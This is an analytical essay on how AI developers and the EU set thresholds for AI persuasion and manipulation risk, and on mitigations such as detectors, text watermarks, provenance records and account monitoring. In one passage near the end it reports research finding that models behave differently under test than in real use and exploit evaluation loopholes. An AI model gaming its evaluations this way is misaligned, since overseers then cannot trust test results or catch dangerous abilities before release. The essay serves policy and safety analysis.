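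That margin only ensures that the company notices in time. If the defence takes another 18 months to build, the warning has to come 24 months before the danger level is reached. In general, the warning level should be T − g(m + L), where T is the danger level, g the monthly gain, m the months between tests and L the lead time of the defence. In the example, this gives 9 points at the slower rate of progress and 3 at the faster one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, moved opinion by about 6 points, so a warning level set for the faster rate would have been reached by 2024.

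Google may adjust its alert thresholds if faster progress makes the safety margin too small. It may also reset a threshold that a model has already reached, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level. Resetting is sensible when the original threshold was a poor guess, but Google does not need anyone outside the company to agree that it was.

Google's testing schedule also has a gap. Google assesses each new frontier model before first releasing it, but repeats the full assessment for later versions only if they seem to have gained meaningful abilities. It judges this by factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, which are poor guides to persuasiveness. For example, the two versions of GPT-4o that differed by more than a third in persuasive effect were apparently the same size. Google may also run shorter versions of its specific tests, which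 would be more likely to detect such a difference.

### OpenAI's persuasion scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) treated persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to act by itself. It graded models by the kind of human persuasion they would make cheap. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare and takes a lot of human work, whereas a model can produce persuasive content up to its own level at almost no cost.

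| Level | The model persuades about as well as | What OpenAI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | A typical opinion piece from a reputable outlet, or a conversation with a random person | Release it |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | No human equivalent: it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Stop developing it |

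These rules applied to the model's rating after safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a model rated "high" before safeguards if they lowered its rating to "medium."

OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium in 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) confirms that its recent models had reached that level by the following spring. Researchers can test for medium by showing some people an opinion piece and others a model's version. Only the next step, to high, could have stopped a release, but researchers cannot test for it, because OpenAI did not define a country-wide change agent and no experiment can randomly assign voters to live through a national political movement. In 2026, models moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters. That is well above "typical human-written content", but the scale gives no way to tell whether it is high.

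In April 2025, OpenAI removed the category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at that scale and cost.
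- The harm is immediate, or nothing can be done to remedy it.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not qualify because it fell outside the company's definition of severe harm, and argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would address them through its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, its investigations of misuse, and work on labelling the origin of content.

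Persuasion fits most of the criteria poorly. An election won by deception may not kill anyone, the Internet Research Agency was already running fake personas in 2016, and the effects measured in experiments fade within months. But the severity requirement can't fully explain why OpenAI left persuasion out, because the 2023 framework also focused on catastrophes and still included it. That framework defined a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of many people. The requirements that a harm be new and immediate seem to have mattered at least as much.

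The removal also discarded the critical level, the top of the scale. OpenAI had written in 2023 that a model at this level would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets. Such a model would be new by any standard, and the damage might be hard to undo. It may never exist, but the same was true of models at the other critical levels, which OpenAI kept.

In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of as a core risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall to see the framework updated but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. In 2023 OpenAI had planned to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, while the 2025 framework mentions fine-tuning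 mainly as something to try if the company intends to release a model's weights.

The new framework has a second list, called research categories, for abilities that do not meet the five criteria but need work now to prepare the company for later. Persuasion is not on that list either. OpenAI promised to keep studying it, but without the commitments that come with a research category, such as developing rigorous tests and publishing summaries of the findings where feasible. This seems a worse omission than the missing threshold for a developer deciding whether to prepare early.

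### Manipulation in law and in other companies' rules

The subject came up again a year later in the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the drafting of its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). The chapter lists democracy among the things it aims to protect, so the harms it covers are not limited to deaths and financial losses.

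The Code makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that companies must always assess. It defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers, particularly in long conversations and when people cannot tell they are being influenced. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), companies that sign must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for every systemic risk they identify.

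The Code leaves each company to choose its own thresholds. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, shows how difficult this is for manipulation. For hacking, METR suggests setting the threshold at a model that succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For manipulation, the template gives no threshold, only an ellipsis after "Risk tier". It does list some mitigations, such as monitoring conversations and agreeing on limits with social media platforms, and two example tests, including the 2024 comparison of GPT-3 with real covert propaganda.

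In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in response to the Code and a Californian law on AI transparency. It names influence operations and election interference as systemic risks. It sets three risk tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it describes "this risk tier" as subject to further research. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better remedy than testing before release.

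OpenAI's public document sets no threshold for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to set measurable thresholds for every identified risk, though the document is only a summary and the full version may contain more. OpenAI has some reason to prefer monitoring, since account records show what operators ask for, but monitoring starts only after release and misses open-weight models. For other risks, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold as a precaution because it could not rule this out, but it can't do the same for manipulation without a threshold.

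In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", enough that severe additional harm could reasonably be expected. Google calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially. It recommends protecting such a model's weights against well-resourced criminals and disloyal staff, but no stronger security, because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

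Anthropic's tiers for influence campaigns instead depend on how little human oversight a model needs. This is easier to measure than influence on a population, because anyone watching a test can count how often a person had to step in. But a model could run a campaign nearly alone and still persuade nobody.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI set two thresholds for each risk, a yellow line and a red line. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine use. A model between the lines is in the yellow zone and needs stronger mitigations and controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or release. When the laboratory applied this scheme in July 2025, it put most models in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, because they influenced people effectively, and none in the red zone. By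 February 2026, Liu and colleagues had found newer reasoning models significantly better at persuasion than earlier ones. A yellow rating that applies to most models gives a developer little help in choosing between them, though it may still be correct.

| Rules | What would count as dangerous | Can a test before release show it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Persuading like a country-wide change agent | No |
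| OpenAI, 2026 | Not defined | No |
| Google, 2026 | Large, systematic changes in belief and behaviour that lead to severe harm | The changes, but not the harm |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Running a whole campaign with under 10% human oversight | The work, but not its effect on real people |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | Crossing a red line for influence on opinions | Yes, under experimental conditions |
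| EU Code, 2025 | Whatever measurable level the company sets | Depends on the company |

These thresholds don't cover every model that propagandists use. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers with the Code and listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The automated campaigns that the New York Times exposed in 2026 ran on downloadable Chinese models.

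### Applying Google's level to Gemini 3 Pro

Google's definition is the easiest to try out, because Akbulut and colleagues have published results for one of Google's own models. A company representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that Google tracks this ability with new tests that include human participants. In Akbulut and colleagues' public policy studies, 46% of people changed sides after talking to Gemini 3 Pro when it had not been instructed to manipulate them, compared with 31% of those who read one-sided cards.

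Deciding whether this result meets Google's definition takes at least six judgements. One is whether a conversation about facial recognition with a paid volunteer is a high-stakes context. The conversation concerned a real policy, but nothing depended on what the participant concluded. Another is whether 15 percentage points is "substantial". The definition contains no number, so a reader who required 10 points would disagree with one who required 20.

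The definition also requires changes in behaviour. Gemini got more people to sign a petition but not clearly more to donate, so whether it meets this requirement depends on which behaviour counts. The word "systematically" is also open to interpretation. Without those instructions, the model clearly changed beliefs about policy and finance but not about health, so someone has to decide whether two subjects out of three are enough.

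Google measures additional harm against a world without generative AI. The cards fit that description, but a propagandist's real alternative might be a skilled human persuader. The best models in 2026 had an advantage of less than 6 points over elite debaters. However, no debater can hold 10,000 conversations in a day, so if the scenario needs that many, the right baseline is close to zero.

The last judgement is whether severe harm would follow, which the test cannot measure directly. Akbulut and colleagues explain that they could not ethically cause real harm to participants, so they measured milder outcomes and treated them as a possible sign of larger harm across a society. Judging harm beyond those outcomes requires estimating its reach and duration.

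The same model can change far more minds when the owner of a popular assistant uses it than when an influence operation does. If the operation again writes to a million people, and 1% stay for a full conversation, it has 10,000 conversations. If Gemini makes an extra 15% of those people change sides, that is 1,500 people, or 600 if 40% still hold the new view a month later. If the owner of a popular assistant used the same model to steer 10 million users, the same rates would give 600,000 people after a month. The eight-week experiment with a covert assistant found about a tenth of the effect of an open conversation, which would reduce this to 60,000, still enough to decide many elections.

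A reasonable reading is that Gemini 3 Pro comes close to the ability in Google's definition for policy and finance, but would not cause severe harm if used at the scale of any influence operation exposed so far. Someone who assumes a different operator could conclude the opposite from the same data. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the manipulation level as a way to track models that people could misuse to change beliefs. The studies are good enough for that, since they can show whether the next model does better. They can't establish whether a model has reached that level until Google specifies who the operator is and how many people it reaches.

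### Whether a rough line is worth having

The usual objection to any such threshold is that disinformation does its harm in small amounts spread over many people. A campaign with slightly more persuasive chatbots is only slightly worse, whereas a terrorist either has a working biological weapon or doesn't. Models just above and just below any threshold will therefore do almost the same damage. A company whose model falls just below the threshold may also feel entitled to do nothing.

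An arbitrary threshold can still be useful, and laws often set one where risk rises smoothly. The risk of a crash increases steadily with the alcohol in a driver's blood, and countries set different limits, but almost any of these limits works better than asking drivers to judge for themselves after drinking. A company three weeks from a launch, with a rival about to release something similar, is also poorly placed to judge. If it has to decide then whether a 14-point effect is too large, the launch will probably go ahead. If a limit was agreed a year earlier, somebody at least has to explain why the company is ignoring it.

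Unlike drivers, AI companies mostly set their own limits and run their own tests, and they can also relax their rules because of what others do. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, Google considers whether a rival's public model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. If two companies reach the manipulation level together, the first to release makes it easier for the other to justify following. OpenAI has a similar clause, with tighter conditions, for the risks it still tracks. It must confirm rigorously that the rival has released such a system, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

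OpenAI's record gives mixed evidence on whether written thresholds constrain developers. The company dropped its persuasion scale when its models were one level below the rating that would have blocked a release, so the scale was never tested against commercial pressure. But written thresholds can evidently burden a company. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed its model Astra as critical for hacking, the first time it had given any model that rating, and accepted that it needed stronger safeguards. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

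OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in August, as Astra approached the threshold. The 2025 version had said that OpenAI would update it before any model became critical, because it had not yet specified what safeguards such a model would need, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. A more important difference from persuasion is that a test can show whether a model has broken into a well-protected system, whereas a company can always dispute what a persuasion result means. An outside judge therefore matters more for persuasion. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, criticises Google for saying that it may involve outsiders "as needed" without saying when, or who inside the company can block a release. Anthropic has at least committed to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

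The case for a rough threshold also depends on what the company must do when a model crosses it. Suppose a persuasion study with several thousand people costs $200,000 and delaying a leading model by six months costs $500 million (both figures are invented). If the company sets the threshold 2 points too low, it wastes $200,000 if the rule requires another study and $500 million if it requires a delay. The objection that no number is right is therefore a serious one for a rule that blocks releases, but it matters very little if the rule only requires a larger test or a closer look at likely operators.

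In April 2026, Google introduced "tracked capability levels", which call for a proportionate response to harm that is significant but not severe. Most of the harm from influence operations would probably fall in this category, so Google could use these levels to cover them. So far, it has set the levels for weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation.

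## What early research on mitigations produced

When a model reaches a threshold, its developer needs a defence that already works. Researchers began building defences against machine-written propaganda in 2019, when models were still too unreliable to interest most propagandists, so it is now possible to judge whether such early work was useful later. Most of the tools from 2019 stopped working well within a few years. Some of the ideas behind them are still in use, and most of the measures that lasted took several years to spread.

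### Four points of intervention

Goldstein and colleagues argued in 2023 that a propagandist who wants to use a language model needs a capable model, access to it, a way to spread its output and an audience that believes it. A mitigation can target any of them.

| Point of intervention | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Output that software can recognise; models that stick to facts | Nearly every developer has to take part |
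| Access to the model | Vetting users, limiting output, closing accounts | Strict companies lose customers to lax ones |
| Spread of content | Records of where content came from; cooperation between platforms and AI companies | Needs agreement across whole industries |
| Formation of belief | Media literacy; tools that help readers check claims | May make people distrust genuine content |

"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" judges each mitigation by four criteria. Technical feasibility is whether anyone can build it. Social feasibility is whether the institutions needed to adopt it have the incentive and legal power to do so, preferably without waiting for others. Downside risk covers side effects such as censorship or bias against particular languages. Impact is how much the measure would reduce the threat if it worked. For example, removing all machine-written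 text from the internet would have an enormous impact but is impossible, while warning people about such text is easy but achieves much less.

These four criteria don't include time. A measure can do well on all of them and still stop working when the next model comes out, or it can work but arrive years too late.

Their proposal to make models more factual shows how the criteria can conflict. It was technically promising, but they warned that a truthful model might also be more persuasive. The 2025 persuasion experiments partly support this warning, since models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. More accurate models are better for ordinary users, but they probably don't hinder propagandists much.

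### Detectors

OpenAI studied detection while it was still deciding whether to release GPT-2. In May 2019 it published text samples from all four sizes of the model, including the largest, which it withheld until November. This gave other researchers six months to build detectors for the largest model's output before they could run the model themselves.

OpenAI's first detector counted words and pairs of words, and learned which were more common in GPT-2's writing. The accuracy of this simple detector fell from 88% on text from the smallest model to 74% on text from the largest. Solaiman and colleagues built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks in a text instead of continuing it. Its accuracy was about 95% on text from the largest model.

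OpenAI's research on detecting GPT-2's text bore on a dispute about whether to publish powerful models. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and reported that its largest version recognised text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. They argued that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself, which would be a reason to release it. OpenAI's result partly contradicted this. RoBERTa was consistently better at recognising GPT-2's text than a GPT-2 model of equivalent size, possibly because RoBERTa can use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas a generator uses only the words before it. If OpenAI's result holds more widely, defenders need samples of a model's writing but not the model itself, and a developer can supply those well before release.

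Detectors trained on a small model's text are less accurate on text from a larger model. In one set of tests, a detector trained on text from the smallest GPT-2 was 99% accurate on that model's text but 79% accurate on text from the largest, which has about twelve times as many parameters. A detector trained on the largest model's text was 96% to 97% accurate on all four GPT-2 sizes. A detector built for today's model is therefore likely to do worse on the next one, unless the developer shares samples early.

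OpenAI judged that 95% accuracy was too low for a detector to work alone, and that people would have to combine it with other evidence. If one article in a hundred is machine-written, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both human-written and machine-written articles, about 84% of the articles it flags will be human-written.

OpenAI tried again in January 2023, two months after it launched ChatGPT, with a public classifier meant to detect text from many models. According to the technology news site DIGIT, it recognised only 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. It was very unreliable on texts of 1,000 characters or fewer, which includes most social media posts, and sometimes gave wrong answers with extremely high confidence. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier detector's 95%,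 because that detector had the easier task of recognising one known model. A platform usually doesn't know which model a propagandist is using.

Even a poor detector can be useful for judging many texts together. Of 200 articles on a website, the 2023 classifier would flag about 52 if a machine had written them all and about 18 if people had. It would rarely flag more than 30 human-written articles by chance, so an investigator could tell the two cases apart without being sure about any single article. This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, which may be wrong if one human author writes in a style that it keeps flagging.

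The Middlebury researchers had made a similar point in 2019. Grover recognised only a small share of their machine-written extremist texts but almost never flagged human writing, so they reasoned that an investigator would have grounds for suspicion if even 1% or 2% of a network's posts were flagged. Their argument remained valid after Grover because it depends on a low rate of false alarms and a large number of posts, not on any particular model.

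Detection from the text alone also has a theoretical limit. If a text is equally likely to have been written by a human or a machine, the best possible detector is right with probability 1/2 + D/2, where D is the total variation distance between human and machine writing. D ranges from 0 if the two are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. At D = 0.9, the best detector is right 95% of the time, and at D = 0.1 only 55%. Solaiman and colleagues concluded in 2019 that if models ever matched human writing exactly, detection from content would not be enough.

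Models haven't reached that point. Commercial detectors such as Pangram still look for habits of phrasing, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) lists a few, including the overuse of "quietly". The training that turns language models into chatbots seems to have given them a recognisable style, which may be why detection from text has kept working for longer than the trend in 2019 suggested. These detectors don't need the developer's cooperation, so people can also use them on text from open-weight models, but they need updating as models' habits change.

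### Watermarks in text

A watermark is a pattern that a developer deliberately puts into a model's output and that only someone with a secret key can detect. Detection therefore doesn't depend on finding accidental differences between human and machine writing.

A language model usually has several reasonable candidates for the next word. After "The weather today was cold and", it might choose "overcast" or "grey", and it normally picks at random. With the method Anthropic uses, the key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. The model will still sometimes choose "overcast" and sometimes "grey", but anyone with the key can check whether its choices fit the pattern. If only one word is right, as in the title of a famous book, the watermark doesn't change it.

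In a simplified version of the test, the key divides the candidates for each word into two halves, "marked" and "unmarked", and the division depends on the preceding words. Human writers don't know which words are marked, so about 50% of their words will be. Suppose the watermark raises this to 60% in the model's text.

| Length of text | Marked words expected in human text | Marked words expected in watermarked text | Human texts that would score as high by chance |
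|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 15 | 18 | About 18% |
| 200 words | 100 | 120 | About 0.3% |
| 1,000 words | 500 | 600 | Fewer than one in a billion |

The 60% figure is invented, and a real watermark is weaker in factual passages and computer code, where the model has fewer free choices. But watermarks are easier to detect in longer text. In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues were unsure whether developers could make text detectable, and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever be able to attribute individual social media posts to a model. Developers have since shown that they can make text detectable, but the doubt about short posts still looks justified.

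Length also matters to regulators. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European code on marking AI content, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts (Uuk 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). She said the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, after discussing it with major providers. Musser's cost model used 40 tokens for a propaganda post, a fifth of that threshold. Investigators might still detect a watermark by testing many posts from the same network together, as with the 2023 classifier.

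The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this family of watermarking methods in 2022. Google DeepMind published its version, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024, after trying it on part of the traffic to its chatbot Gemini. Users rated watermarked answers about as highly as ordinary ones, and people who compared the two side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in 2026 and saw no effect on quality in its own tests.

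These tests found very little downside risk from watermarking, but its effect on influence operations is still unknown, partly because few people can check for the marks. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company's detector was still in private preview in early December 2026, open to some businesses and to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers.

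A positive result suggests only that Claude wrote, translated or heavily edited the text. An honest charity that uses Claude to translate its press releases will produce marked text too. The watermark contains nothing about the user, so an investigator who finds it on a fake news site would still need Anthropic's records to learn whose account produced the text. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the text may be too short for the watermark to be detected or may come from another company's model.

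### Provenance records and the duty to mark

Provenance standards record where a piece of content came from. The best known is C2PA, named after a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. It attaches a cryptographically signed note to a file that identifies, for example, the camera that took a picture or the AI model that made it. Camera manufacturers and photo-editing software use the standard, and Claude adds such notes to the image files it produces.

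The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports that C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but that adoption across the industry was still uneven. Membership doesn't measure impact, because a signed provenance note helps readers only if a platform keeps and displays it, and a text post has no image file to carry one.

Goldstein and colleagues also discussed "radioactive data", which is data altered so that models trained on it can be identified. Researchers at Meta had done this with imperceptible changes to images, and the method worked even when the altered images made up only 1% of a model's training data. Nobody knew whether it would work for text, and the text watermarks that developers now use take a different approach.

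European law has done more than voluntary agreement to spread the marking of AI output. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI systems to mark output in a form that software can read. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December, the deadline set by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

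A voluntary code sets out how companies can comply, and about 190 organisations have signed it. According to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, the code accepts logging, in which a provider keeps records to compare with a text later, only as a supplement. Progress on text has been slower than on other media. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* that OpenAI's watermarking still focused mainly on images and audio, although most of the operations OpenAI has exposed used its models for text.

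Organisations that use AI systems, which the Act calls deployers, must visibly label deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the extra four months applied only to machine-readable marking by providers, so deployers' duties have been in force since August.

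Under the exception for human review, a state broadcaster whose editors check each article would not have to label its text, however misleading. LKM's software published Claude's articles automatically on its fake news sites, so the labelling rule would probably apply to similar sites aimed at European readers. Covert operators are unlikely to label their work, but authorities may find a failure to label easier to prove than an intention to deceive.

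Platforms could make a difference by showing readers that content is machine-made. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI generated the content. He adds that AI providers will have to work with platforms to display the marks.

### Access controls and account monitoring

OpenAI decided early on to control access to its models. After releasing GPT-2 in stages, it offered GPT-3 in 2020 only as a service. At first, it asked applicants how they planned to use the model and could revoke access if they used it for something else. By late 2021, it had replaced this application process with a faster, more automated sign-up.

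Goldstein and colleagues saw that vetting customers was hard to sustain because companies competing for business have an incentive to ask fewer questions than their rivals. Propagandists can then go to whichever company asks the fewest. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 began to write shared norms in 2022, but they could not bind anyone else. Account monitoring has lasted better, perhaps because it causes honest customers much less trouble.

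Monitoring now has the clearest results of any mitigation, including OpenAI's exposure of 30 covert operations. Most reports of these operations date from 2024 or later, at least four years after GPT-3 became available. Some of that delay reflects propagandists' slow adoption of language models rather than the time needed to develop monitoring. Open-weight models limit the effect of monitoring, as Musser's cost estimates showed.

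Solaiman and colleagues expected in 2019 that metadata, the information surrounding a text, would remain central to countering misuse however well models wrote. Their examples included how long an account takes to write a text, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. Platforms already used such signals against human trolls and simple bots. The prediction has held up well. For example, the timing of LKM's articles helped reveal that its sites were coordinated.

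### Measures aimed at audiences

Researchers built some early tools to help readers recognise machine-written text. GLTR, released in 2019, highlighted each word according to how predictable it was to a language model. Solaiman and colleagues report that it raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. But it relied on statistical patterns in text from models like GPT-2, and Goldstein and colleagues noted that similar methods did worse on larger models such as GPT-3.

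Prebunking instead teaches people to recognise manipulation, regardless of who or what produced it. It shows them a harmless example of a technique, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options, before they encounter real uses of it. Psychologists began studying this kind of "inoculation" in the early 1960s. In 2022, researchers from Cambridge and Google's Jigsaw unit reported that short videos shown as YouTube advertisements improved viewers' recognition of such techniques by about 5% on average.

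The gain from prebunking is small for each viewer, but advertisements can reach millions of people cheaply. Recognising a manipulation technique in a quiz is much easier than resisting it in a nine-minute conversation with a chatbot that answers every objection. Prebunking doesn't depend on flaws in a model's writing, so a better model doesn't necessarily make it obsolete, but the evidence for it comes mostly from static messages.

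Media literacy campaigns can also make people doubt genuine material. Learning about deepfakes had this effect in one experiment. This risk is a good reason to teach specific techniques instead of general suspicion.

### Which work lasted, and how long it took

| Measure | Research or policy began | First use | Position in late 2026 | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 2019 | 2019 | Commercial products, which need updating | About 95% accuracy on GPT-2; the 2023 classifier caught 26% of AI text |
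| Text watermarks | 2022 | By 2024, in Gemini | On all current Claude models; EU duty to mark text | No visible loss of quality; effect on operations unknown |
| C2PA records | 2021 | First specification in 2022 | Over 6,000 members and affiliates; uneven adoption | Effect on operations unknown |
| Hosted access and monitoring | 2019 | 2020 | Routine at OpenAI and Anthropic | 30 operations exposed by OpenAI |
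| Prebunking | Early 1960s | 2022, as large-scale advertising | Public campaigns | About 5% better recognition |

Tools that relied on faults in a model's writing became outdated fastest. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and GLTR both exploited differences between human and machine writing that shrank as models improved. These tools took only a few months to develop, so researchers could have built them after each model came out, and to some extent had to. The lasting results of that work were knowledge of how to build a detector and the warning not to rely on text alone.

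Watermarking depends much less on the model because it changes only how the model picks among its likely next words. Anthropic has added its watermark to models as different as Claude Opus 3, from 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026. A laboratory that developed a watermark on a weak model could have used much the same method on a strong one years later. Account monitoring can also be reused with stronger models, since a propagandist needs an account to use a hosted model, however good it is.

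Watermarking is the most useful case for estimating lead time. About two years passed between Aaronson's proposal and a tested method running in a large product, and another two passed before the AI Act made other leading developers adopt something similar. The Act entered into force in August 2024, two years before its marking duty began. A reasonable estimate is therefore a few months for a detector, one or two years for a measure that a single company can introduce alone, and four years or more for one that needs the whole industry. C2PA has gone more than five years without consistent adoption.

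These estimates are probably too short for research starting today on an untested idea, because most of them come from measures that succeeded. Radioactive data for text, for example, has no lead time to include, and a developer can't know in advance which new ideas will turn out the same way.

Faster AI research may shorten the technical part of the work. It will probably shorten the rest less, because agreement among 190 signatories depends on meetings, legal advice and commercial interests. At the rate METR estimated for Anthropic, a four-year lead time would bring as much progress as seven and a half years did before.

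## Whether to research mitigations before a threshold is reached

A defence that needs a whole industry to cooperate takes four years or more, and forecasts of when propagandists will make one necessary have been nearly useless for timing. Developers and governments therefore have to decide whether to start work on a defence before they know exactly what it is for. This decision covers three kinds of action, which people often argue about as if they were one. Research produces knowledge or a prototype, such as a tested watermark. Deployment puts a measure into use. Restriction limits who can have a model or what they can do with it. Many objections to acting early apply mainly to restriction and are much weaker against research.

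### What waiting for evidence costs

Acting early may be wasteful, but waiting may be dangerous. This evidence dilemma is most severe when capabilities jump suddenly. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that waiting for stronger evidence in such cases could make mitigation impossible. Open-weight models are the clearest example, since nobody can recall the weights after release.

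The same report suggests early warning systems as a partial solution. Some trigger particular measures when new evidence of a risk appears, and others require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. A company with a good warning system can start mitigation research when the warning comes, instead of starting now or waiting for harm.

But the warning has to come early enough, and somebody has to notice it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly behave differently in tests than in real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A company could then learn that its model had passed a persuasion threshold only after propagandists had been using it for months. Setting the warning level lower helps, but in the earlier example of a persuasion threshold, fast progress required a level so low that a small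 model had already passed it by 2024, which is a reason to start mitigation research now.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which is mostly about more extreme dangers, argues for deferring action on some risks. Precautionary measures based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, and later evidence may show that a worry was unfounded or suggest a better approach. The paper rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe, and it defers action on other risks only on the assumption that safety research speeds up in the meantime, so that people see a danger coming in time to respond. Influence operations usually do their harm gradually, so this reasoning might justify deferring restrictions on them, but not deferring the research that would show when restrictions are needed.

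Waiting for evidence can also keep it from being gathered. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a very high standard of proof can make it harder to gather the information people need. For example, AI companies may not publish regular counts of the influence operations they remove unless they are required to. Governments that wait for proof of growing harm before requiring these counts may never get that proof.

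### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in February 2019 started the first real argument about acting early on language models. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research organisation had previously been known to keep AI work secret for safety reasons. Many researchers called the decision a publicity stunt. One of them, Matt Gardner, complained in a post quoted by The Next Web that journalists had seen the large model's results in advance but no researcher he knew of had.

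Lowe (2019), a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, accepted in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that outsiders couldn't rule out a wish for publicity. Whatever the motive, Lowe thought researchers needed to decide how to handle work that could be misused. Lowe argued that they would eventually build something people could use maliciously, and that it made little sense to wait until then to decide. If most researchers ignored the consequences of their work, those who cared would always be catching up.

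Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for releasing GPT-2 in *OpenAI*, an article in The Gradient. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, so governments have to restrict access to them. But a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later gave everyone the same ability, and society coped fairly well because everyone knew about it. By this argument, withholding GPT-2 would delay the awareness that protects people. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

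Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that text is different from pictures. People use pictures mostly to support what they say in words, so they can be suspicious of pictures and still communicate. If they become suspicious of all text from strangers, they lose much of what makes the internet useful. Zelikman considered how people might adapt. Websites could verify every user, but that would threaten anonymity, and Twitter had verified only about 0.1% of its users. People could trust only those they already knew, but that would create echo chambers. They could write longer texts than a model could, but models would soon catch up.

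Zelikman was also less worried about single false stories than about faked public opinion. Somebody had flooded a US government consultation on internet regulation with fake comments, which were detected because their format was nearly identical. A language model could make such comments harder to detect by varying each one.

Later evidence counts against Zhang's argument, though not decisively. In the covert-assistant experiment, people changed their minds far more when the AI was openly trying to persuade them, so knowing about the attempt evidently doesn't fully protect them. Awareness may still protect people better against fake crowds than against arguments, but it can also make them doubt genuine material.

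### Who the delay held back

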